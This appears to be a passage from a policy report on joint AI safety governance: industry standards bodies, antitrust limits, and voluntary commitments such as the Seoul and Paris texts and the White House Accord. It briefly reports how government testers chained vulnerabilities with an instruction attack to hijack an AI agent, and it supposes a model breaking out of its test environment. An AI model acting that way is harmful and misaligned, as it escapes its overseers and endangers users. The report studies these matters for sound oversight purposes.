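The choice of members affects most other decisions about how a joint body works. Three or four leading developers can meet every week and share information they wouldn't share with fifty participants, but they end up writing rules for companies that had no say. If the body admits everyone and requires unanimity, the member with the weakest framework can veto anything stricter, so the text will drift towards the minimum that all members accept. One way to address this is to use different groups for different work. Writing a test method involves few secrets, so outside evaluators, deployers and small developers can take part. A much smaller group should handle the details of a live attack.

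Companies will probably have to provide most of the money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, argues that a body able to test the most powerful models needs first-rate technical staff and a great deal of computing power, and that industry should pay for most of it. But a company paying a voluntary subscription can cancel it after an unwelcome result. A levy that members set several years ahead, scaled to what each spends on training, would make that harder.

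Voting rules can let a single commercial interest block a standard, as an American dispute about electrical conduit shows. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopted as law, was due to vote on approving plastic conduit. Steel conduit makers and their allies recruited about 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that the leading steel conduit producer was not immune from antitrust law for its actions. If an AI body gave one vote to each of three founding developers, a single commercial interest would have the majority from the first day without recruiting anyone. A safer rule is that no one group, whether large developers, small developers, deployers or evaluators, can pass or block a standard alone.

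A joint body also needs some secrecy. If it publishes a working attack, people will use it, and if it publishes its test questions, developers can train on them. Neither risk applies to the test methods, the list of models assessed, the date and result of each assessment, or the reasons of anyone who disagreed. No company framework promises outside evaluators the freedom to publish, perhaps because no company wants to be the only one that allows it. A rule for all members of the joint body would remove that worry.

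Government's part can range from observer to final judge, and the bodies that exist or are under discussion cover most of that range.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has the longest record. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they made their safety promises at the White House. Their joint announcement set out four aims: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with outsiders, and support the use of AI to address large social problems. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* adds a plan for a public library of solutions to support industry standards. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

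The founders kept control of the design. Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI* reports that membership was open to companies that developed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety in doing so, and took part in joint projects. These terms excluded universities, campaign groups, and deployers without a frontier model of their own. The founders planned to consult governments and civil society about the design and to appoint an advisory board with a range of backgrounds, but they left the charter and funding to a working group and an executive board.

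The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* introduces a fund of over $10 million for outside research on evaluating advanced models. The four companies and several philanthropic donors paid for it, and the Forum saw it as an important part of keeping the companies' White House pledge to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities. The fund is a real contribution, though small compared with what the companies spend on one large model.

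In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six members had signed an agreement to share information. The agreement covers flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, with an initial focus on CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks. If one member finds a universal attack like the seven that the UK AI Security Institute found in ChatGPT agent, it can warn the other five before someone tries the same attack on their models. Companies would probably not give rivals this information without first agreeing on who may see it. But agreeing to share warnings does not commit members to act on them. Companies outside the Forum also don't automatically receive the warnings, and some of them may have the same flaws.

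The Forum has also published technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice, covering capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessment. These reports are useful to newcomers who need to know how the leading companies approach a problem, but they are not binding.

Outsiders can't easily judge what all this has changed, because members would keep successful warnings quiet. The frameworks are easier to judge, and they show limited convergence. Two years after the Forum began, its founding members still measured biological risk against different baselines, and by early 2026 they disagreed on whether to have a cyber threshold at all. Even so, the Forum seems to have given rivals a safe place to talk, which is worth having.

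### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger measure, a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under a federal regulator. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of the year. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AI with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain was probably only a few years away.

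The idea quickly won support from rivals. Fortune (2026) lists Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft among its endorsers, along with the heads of Block and Box. The government seemed interested too. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that followed the same model and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

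Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile begun discussing an AI safety standards body. etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) says that their working group had met several times since July. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also says that the talks were under way before Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development. OpenAI publicly confirmed the talks on 15 September.

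By then the government's support was weakening. The most detailed account is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, a technology news site. White House officials had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would step in further. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the leading developers must set up a standards body even without government support.

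On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李 gives its reported tasks:

- supporting third-party tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
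- spelling out how each developer should carry out the voluntary commitments it has already made
- certifying outside auditors.

Spelling out existing commitments deserves more attention than it has had. This means going through them clause by clause and replacing phrases like "as appropriate" with who will act, what will prompt them to act, and by what date. No organisation has yet done this for several companies at once, so SAFA would be useful even if it did only this.

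The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, who could become a member, or how it would divide the work with the government's own testers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Both 李 and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) name Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden White House, as possible leaders. ETV Bharat says the companies had approached both, but 李 says only that they had not yet contacted everyone on the list. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was under consideration as a scientific adviser. Choosing her would bring in expertise from outside the companies, but METR also evaluates their models, so SAFA would need a rule about who certifies METR.

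As of 4 December 2026, SAFA still seems to be a plan. No major outlet appears to have reported a launch, and one aggregator's claim in October that it was already operating is too weak to outweigh that lack of coverage. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from the start of December, reports "no real enforcement" since September and does not mention SAFA.

Losing government backing changes the design more than the companies' continued comparison to FINRA suggests. Hassabis's plan had a federal supervisor and a path from voluntary to compulsory reviews. SAFA keeps the plan's industry funding but, according to current reports, has neither, so a developer that dislikes a finding could leave.

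### Government evaluators as partners

Government can still take part without supervising the body. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute both test developers' models by agreement, but neither can block a release.

Their work on ChatGPT agent shows what such a partner adds. The British institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse, while CAISI tested whether an attacker could hijack the agent. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new software vulnerabilities. CAISI's engineers at first judged them useless, because other defences seemed to stop anyone exploiting them. They then found that a skilled attacker could combine the vulnerabilities with an attack on the AI's own instructions to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate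 the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

Government evaluators also have access to classified information, which matters most for nuclear risks and attacks by foreign states. Their weaknesses are limited capacity and dependence on companies for access to models. ETV Bharat reports doubts within the industry about whether CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine the newest models properly. Some members of the SAFA working group want to add more tests to CAISI's existing work. An evaluator that relies on voluntary access also has a reason to be tactful, since the company could refuse to provide its next model.

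A sensible division would leave classified work and tests of national security risks with CAISI and the British institute, and have SAFA agree on common methods and certify private auditors. Developers would then face fewer duplicate tests. The government evaluators should also see the private auditors' full results. Otherwise, a company could publicly pass an easy audit, and the people best able to notice that it was easy would never see the details.

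Governments can convene companies as well as test their models. On 3 December 2026, American officials met the signatories of the White House Accord and set dates for some of its promises, including hiring an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Open specifications

Another way to create a shared practice is to publish a technical specification that anyone can use, member or not. The Appia Foundation plans to publish open specifications for AI assessment. To be useful, such a specification would have to fix the details that make two results comparable: the version of the model, whether its refusals are switched on, the tools it may use, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the form of the report. The common cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose depends on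 these details, because two testers who give the same model different budgets could place it on different sides of the threshold.

The content provenance standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) shows how far an open specification can spread. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, when manipulated images were already a concern but AI image generators were not yet widely used. The specification lets a camera or program attach a signed record of where a file came from, how it was edited and whether AI generated it. A cryptographic hash ties the record to the content and a digital signature identifies the issuer, so software can detect later changes to the record or the content.

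Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2024. By then Leica was selling a camera that digitally signed its photographs, and OpenAI was attaching C2PA provenance records to generated images. Direct competitors had adopted the same format, although no law required all of them to use it.

The results for ordinary users are less impressive. The records are easy to remove, and many platforms remove them when someone uploads a file. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave users any indication that the video was not real, in a notice in the description. So the number of companies that have adopted a specification can be a poor measure of whether it benefits the people it is meant to protect.

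C2PA also had an easier task than a safety body would. A camera maker benefits from signing its photographs, reveals no secrets by doing so, and never has to withdraw a product because of what the record contains. A specification for reporting test results could spread in much the same way, because it saves evaluators and customers work. But a rule requiring a developer to stop selling its best model could not spread this way, because every company that adopted it would be hoping that its rivals did too.

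### Is it a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has made the harshest criticism of the standards talks. The Straits Times reports that he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but says the dispute is about who writes them and whose interests they protect. He may be right, but Cohere also has an interest in the outcome, because its framework had the lowest score of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, and a demanding common standard would be harder for it to meet than for most.

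Safety rules can protect large companies by imposing costs that are harder for others to absorb. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's latest proposals "regulatory capture" because audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large developer with one family of models can absorb. He argues that they don't work for the many small custom models that businesses build. The usual reply is to limit the rules to the most capable models, as all the main proposals do. This answers much of Sacks's point, provided the threshold doesn't gradually come to cover every developer as ordinary models improve.

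Open-model developers publish their weights, so they cannot monitor how people use a model, ban a suspicious account or withdraw the model later. A standard that requires continuous monitoring would therefore exclude them, even if it never mentioned open models. An exemption for small companies would not solve this problem. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers would probably fall outside SAFA's first round of assessments but could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. They would then be subject to rules that closed developers had written around their own products.

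Open models need stronger evidence of safety before release than closed models, because people can download them, remove their safeguards and keep them for good. Developers of open models should help write the standard for that evidence. A joint body could set the required result, such as a limit on how much the model helps a novice after someone has tried to remove its refusals, and let each developer decide how to reach it. Civil society groups should also take part in these discussions, because they have no product to sell and represent people who would suffer from an accident, whereas every company involved gains from a lenient rule that applies equally to all.

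Meta's objection goes further. According to ETV Bharat, Meta believes that no private or public entity should govern AI across the industry, and that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Zuckerberg argues that companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. This argument has some force when the harm falls on a company's own customers, who can leave, but much less when it falls on strangers, as it would with a biological weapon. Amodei replies that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI argues that common standards would keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

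Meta is also less absolute in practice than its position suggests. It joined the Frontier Model Forum in 2024 and signed the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

### What rivals may agree on

Antitrust law limits all of this, and Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that doing so could look like "moat digging".

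American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful.

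Agreements on technical standards carry less legal risk, within limits. A 2004 statute directs courts to weigh the benefits of a standards organisation's work against the harm to competition, and exempts an organisation that has notified the authorities from triple damages. To qualify, the organisation must follow procedures that include openness, a balance of interests and due process. These protections do not cover the participating companies. A body run by only three developers might well fail the balance requirement, so opening up membership would help with both Gomez's complaint and the legal risk.

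Rivals have most freedom to agree on how to run a test, what an incident report contains and what qualifies someone as an auditor, while each company still decides alone whether to release its model. The antitrust risk grows as they move towards joint release dates, a shared pause or a refusal to deal with companies that lack the body's certificate. A purely private body is therefore least able to adopt the measures that do most to slow a race. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities looks to an antitrust lawyer like an agreement among competitors to hold back a better product. The limits may be well justified, but the companies would probably need a statute or a formal exemption before they could safely agree to them.

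### Hassabis's body and Amodei's agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers whose models exceed a threshold of computing power would have to submit them to a qualified third party, which would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If a model presented an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

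| | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at the start | Voluntary, before release | Support for third-party tests; its own role undecided | Compulsory above a computing threshold |
| Government's role | Oversees the body | None in running it | Runs the tests or authorises private testers |
| Power to block a release | None at first; market access could later depend on approval | None announced | Government, from the first day |
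| What it needs to begin | Companies' agreement and federal backing | Companies' agreement | A law |

Altman has suggested a third model, an American-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) finds that all three men want outside testing before release and differ mainly over whether government alone should have the final say.

Hassabis and Amodei disagree less than the comparison of a brokers' association with an aviation regulator implies. Amodei would accept private organisations as testers if the government authorised and inspected them, and Hassabis's body could be one of these. They disagree mainly about the early years. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer could ignore a bad result until the rules became binding, and the companies paying for the body would have a say in when that happened. Amodei's agency could act on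 a bad result from the start, but Congress would first have to create it. An agency can also fail by hiring too few people who understand the models or by blocking a company that has annoyed the president.

Neither SAFA, the industry body, nor safety legislation is in place yet. SAFA has the advantage of speed, though a smaller one than its supporters hoped in July. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterm elections have made legislation more likely, which weakens the case for treating SAFA as the only option.

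The two could also work in sequence. If SAFA published its test methods, its criteria for auditors and the results of its assessments, a later agency could adopt them in months and enforce them with penalties. If SAFA kept them confidential, the agency would have to redo the work. But starting with the private body risks delaying legislation. The White House has already told the companies to agree among themselves before it does more, and once they have set up a body, Congress may decide to wait too.

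## Writing a joint commitment

Between July 2023 and November 2026, AI companies and governments agreed on four voluntary joint texts about safety: the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the Seoul summit, the White House Accord, and the Paris call for AI safety and security. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed all four, so the texts are a fair record of what two leading developers are willing to sign.

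### Eight promises at the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration, which published them as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies undertook to:

1. have internal and external teams attack their models to look for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
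3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves and from their own staff
4. give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws
5. develop ways of telling users that AI made a recording or an image
6. report publicly on what their models can and can't do, and what they are suitable for
7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as disease and climate change.

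Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI did not sign.

Some of these promises are much easier to break than others. If a company releases a major model without a report on its limitations, anyone can see that the report is missing. But almost any AI company could claim to be helping with disease or climate change, and it would probably have done that work anyway.

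Promises about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023. The text names GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models already available then. This was a clear threshold at the time, and it limited the promises to a handful of future models, but by late 2026 many fairly ordinary models exceed that threshold. The companies also said they intended the promises to last until a law covered much the same issues, so there is no fixed end date.

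### Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the next text at the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen companies as its first signatories. The UK government published it as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 and last added signatories in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twenty companies, including all seven of the first White House signatories, along with xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Cohere and IBM. It also lists Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI from China, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. None of the other three texts has a Chinese signatory.

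AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes the text as three outcomes that companies should achieve. The outcomes are that companies manage the risks of their models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and are open about it with outsiders. To manage risk, a company has to:

- assess its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
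- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds
- refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't.

The last of these is the strongest promise in any of the four texts, though each company chooses the threshold that triggers it.

The governments got twenty companies to agree to the joint commitment in an unusual way, by asking each one to write its own safety framework and publish it before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Negotiating a common threshold for biological weapons would have taken years, and the companies still don't have one. Companies in Abu Dhabi and San Francisco could both accept the request because neither had to accept the other's rules.

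This method makes the main duty easy to check, since on the day of the deadline a company either has a framework on its website or doesn't. It also produces texts that a common template can draw on. But a short, vague framework meets the deadline as well as a good one, and even what counted as a "framework" was open to argument. METR records that IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The governments could have settled such cases in advance with a one-page annex listing what a framework must contain, and they would have lost few signatures by doing so.

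### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both have safety frameworks and both signed the earlier commitments in 2023 and at Seoul.

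The text is short, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment here means whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
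- **An internal team.** The company gives a team the power to make sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

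The companies also agree to meet to set standards and best practices, and accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not choose a common auditor or testing method. Six auditors could therefore use six methods, and their results would be hard to compare.

The September text had no dates. The White House announced some after officials met the companies on 3 December, and CNA reports them with the verbs that go with each:

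| By | What the companies are to do | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Will aim |

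Three of these are promises, but the companies only aim for the board committee to meet by February, so a company that misses that date won't have broken a promise. In September, the companies had promised the committee itself without this hedge. They may have added it because of board schedules or the time it takes to find suitable directors.

The promises also require less than they seem to. The companies have to announce a process for implementing controls by the end of December, but the controls themselves can come later. They can also hire an auditor by that date without the auditor having examined anything. The "minimum internal standards" could be a single set shared by all six companies, or each company could write its own and keep it private. If the companies publish the standards, outsiders can compare them as they now compare frameworks, but CNA mentions no duty to publish, so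 the standards may remain private.

A small change of wording could matter too. In September the companies promised that models would not enter systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement says "unexpected". If a company's own tests show that a model sometimes breaks out of its test environment, another break-out would be unintended but hardly unexpected. The White House was summarising a meeting and probably meant nothing by the change, but a joint text should use one word throughout.

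### The Paris call

The most recent text came out of a meeting that Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, partly by video. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch foreign ministry published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) gives the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office:

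- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Civil society groups:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit notes. xAI, Nvidia and Amazon are also absent from the list. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but none of their countries is on the Canadian list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first endorsers, which seems to be a mistake. The call remains open to new signatories.

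ABC Color has the fullest account of the contents. Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, building on an existing international network of government testing bodies. Evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. They will also strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and study whether they need a new international mechanism for this.

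The call then assigns duties by role. Developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, create ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Policymakers promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report serious risks. The call is the only one of the four texts in which governments take on substantial duties.

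Libnanews notes in *International security of the AI* (2026) that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak. The call's most useful idea is probably its repository, because test results in one format would let outsiders compare models without decoding each company's risk labels. But the repository still needs someone to run it and a date for the first entries.

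### The four texts side by side

| Text | Trigger | Action | Deadline | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | A model more powerful than those of July 2023, for the promises about models | Eight actions, including attack tests and protection of weights | None | A public report on each major new model | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | A severe risk that reaches the company's own threshold | Publish a framework; don't develop or deploy if safeguards can't contain the risk | February 2025, for the framework | The framework itself, and public information on how the company applies it | None |
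| White House Accord, 2026 | None; the controls run during training and deployment | Controls, internal team, external auditor, board committee | None at signing; dates added in December | Reports to a board committee | None; "morally binding", in Trump's words |
| Paris call, 2026 | A serious incident, for the duty to report | Disclosure, outside evaluation, shutdown mechanisms | None announced | Non-sensitive test results in a public repository | None announced |

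The last column is nearly empty, as one would expect of voluntary texts. The other columns are more encouraging because the texts have different gaps. Seoul has a threshold, the Accord has an outside auditor and Paris has a public repository. A drafter could combine these by having an auditor check each company against its own published thresholds, with the results going into the repository. Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted all three parts separately, so they would find it awkward to call the combination unreasonable. Google and Meta have accepted the threshold and the outside auditor.

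A voluntary commitment can also include penalties other than fines. The host government could publish a quarterly list of which companies had met which deadlines, or a company that missed two deadlines could lose the right to call itself a signatory. These penalties are mild, but they would apply automatically, so no official would have to decide whether to embarrass a company the president likes.

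### Making an Accord clause checkable

The Accord's third clause has an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Outsiders need to be able to rely on this clause more than any other, but it does badly on the clause test (who acts, on what trigger, how, by when and with what evidence). It commits the company to act but doesn't name a responsible officer. No event triggers an assessment, and the December dates cover only hiring the auditor or evaluator. The evidence goes to a board committee.

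The worst problem is the phrase "as intended", because the company decides what it intends, and one with weak controls that work as planned would pass. The "or" in "auditor or evaluator" is also a problem. An auditor typically checks whether a company follows its procedures, while an evaluator tests what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold. A company could therefore hire an accountancy firm to confirm that the internal team exists and holds meetings, without anyone testing the safeguards by attacking them.

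A checkable version might read:

> By 31 December 2026 the company will hire an external auditor and publish the auditor's name, fee and any other business with the company. By 30 June 2027, and every year after that, the auditor will assess whether the company follows its published safety framework, and will have specialists test the safeguards. It will begin an extra assessment within 14 days of any incident in which a model enters a system without permission. The company's head of safety will provide the models, logs and staff the auditor asks for, and the auditor will record every refusal. The auditor will send its full report to the board committee and to CAISI. Within 30 days it will also publish which controls it tested, which failed and what it could not examine, and the company will publish a date for repairing each failure.

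Tying the audit to the published framework makes the biggest difference. All six signatories had already promised to write a framework, either at the Seoul summit or, like Nvidia, by joining its commitments later, but the Accord's four clauses don't mention frameworks. The link gives the auditor a standard that the public can also read. A company could respond by weakening its framework, but it would have to do so publicly.

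The list of refusals is there because companies will sometimes have good reasons to withhold things, such as a customer's private data. Fewer companies would probably sign if the auditor had an absolute right of access. A right to refuse, with a public record of each refusal, should put off fewer of them and still show readers how much the auditor saw. The numbers of days are placeholders. The new clause is about six times as long as the old one, which partly explains why a text for six chief executives and a president to sign at one event wasn't written this way.

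### What a drafter has to give up

More companies will sign a weak text than a strong one, and it isn't obvious which does more good. Suppose six developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a serious accident, for a total of 0.12 expected accidents a year. If only two sign a strong text that halves a signatory's risk, it prevents an average of 0.02 accidents a year. That is more than the 0.012 prevented if all six sign a weak text that cuts the risk by a tenth.

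Now suppose that one careless developer has a 7% chance of an accident each year and the other five have a 1% chance each. The total is the same, but the careless company is the least likely to sign anything strong. If two careful companies sign the strong text, it prevents only 0.01 accidents a year, while the weak text still prevents 0.012. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows that who signs can matter more than how many sign. A drafter should ask which companies carry most of the risk and how strong a text those companies would accept.

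One way to soften this choice is to write a short core for everyone, add optional annexes, and publish a list of who has signed which. If Google signed only a core on incident reporting while Anthropic and OpenAI also signed an annex on audits, people would ask Google why it hadn't signed the annex.

A joint commitment can also be written to take effect only when enough developers have joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least eleven parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. Under such a rule, a developer could accept an expensive safeguard without fearing that it would be the only one paying for it. This would suit duties such as audits and incident reports, but a joint promise to delay releases would raise antitrust problems however many companies joined.

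A joint commitment also has to cover companies with different roles. The Accord gives the same four duties to Nvidia, whose main business is chips, and OpenAI, whose main business is models. A uniform text is quick to write, and no signatory can complain that a rival got easier terms, but it fits some companies poorly. The Paris signatories include Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, and Synthesia, which sells AI-made video. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, whereas Hugging Face can remove a file but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. If "shutdown mechanism" means the same thing for both, either Hugging Face has promised something impossible or the phrase means very little.

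Under the Paris call, each actor takes on responsibilities according to its role. That is the right principle, but it makes it easy for companies to blame one another. After an incident, the developer might blame the company that removed a safeguard, which might blame the cloud provider for not noticing. A simple remedy is to give the developer every duty by default, unless another company has accepted it in writing. Developers would then have a strong reason to get those acceptances, and investigators would know which company to contact first.

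The remaining trade-off is between fixed rules and room to adapt. The 2023 text shows how a fixed reference point can become outdated. The Accord instead uses words such as "robust", which won't go out of date because they have no exact meaning. Adding dates at a later meeting, as the White House did, is a reasonable compromise because the companies could sign quickly and settle details once they had started work. The risk is that the later wording may be weaker, as it was for the board committee.

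A better arrangement is to fix the duty in the main text and put the numbers in an annex that the signatories review every six months. If they can't agree on a new number, the old one stands. Otherwise a company that wanted a looser rule could wait for the old number to lapse.

### How people received the Accord

The signatories were pleased with the Accord. Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step in a post reproduced by The Western Journal, and told reporters that "this is a start". Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and regards the pact as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

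Among outsiders, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gave the Accord qualified support. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judges it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. This reservation is more informative than the support, since libertarians tend to prefer private arrangements to new agencies.

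Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the approach. He told NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that the only way to reduce the harm is through robust legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers, whose harmful effects fall on the public.

Critics made the same complaint about the other texts. When the Seoul commitments came out, Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, called them an important step but said they would obviously need regulation alongside them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents of the Paris call, but that it wouldn't work without regulators to follow it up.

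Pascal is probably right that a voluntary text can't replace liability, since nothing in the Accord makes a company pay the people it harms. But "the only way" goes too far, because courts and regulators need evidence, and companies now hold most of it. Regular outside audits would produce some, though they would also give a company's lawyers a reason to want the auditor's report short and vague, in case a plaintiff obtains it. A drafter can make this harder by specifying in the joint text what the report must contain, before anyone knows what the auditor will find.

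## Checking whether companies do what they promised

OpenAI says in its framework that it won't release a High-risk model until the model's safeguards are good enough. Anyone can check the system card to see whether OpenAI described some safeguards before the launch. A tester with access to the model can find out whether those safeguards stop an attack. But only someone inside the company, with access to its records and staff, can find out whether OpenAI ran its tests as described, whether anybody objected to the launch, and whether a more capable model was already running unprotected on the company's own servers.

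Each of these three levels of checking costs more than the one before and needs more cooperation from the company. Most of what outsiders know about whether companies keep their promises comes from the first level, reading.

### Reading what companies publish

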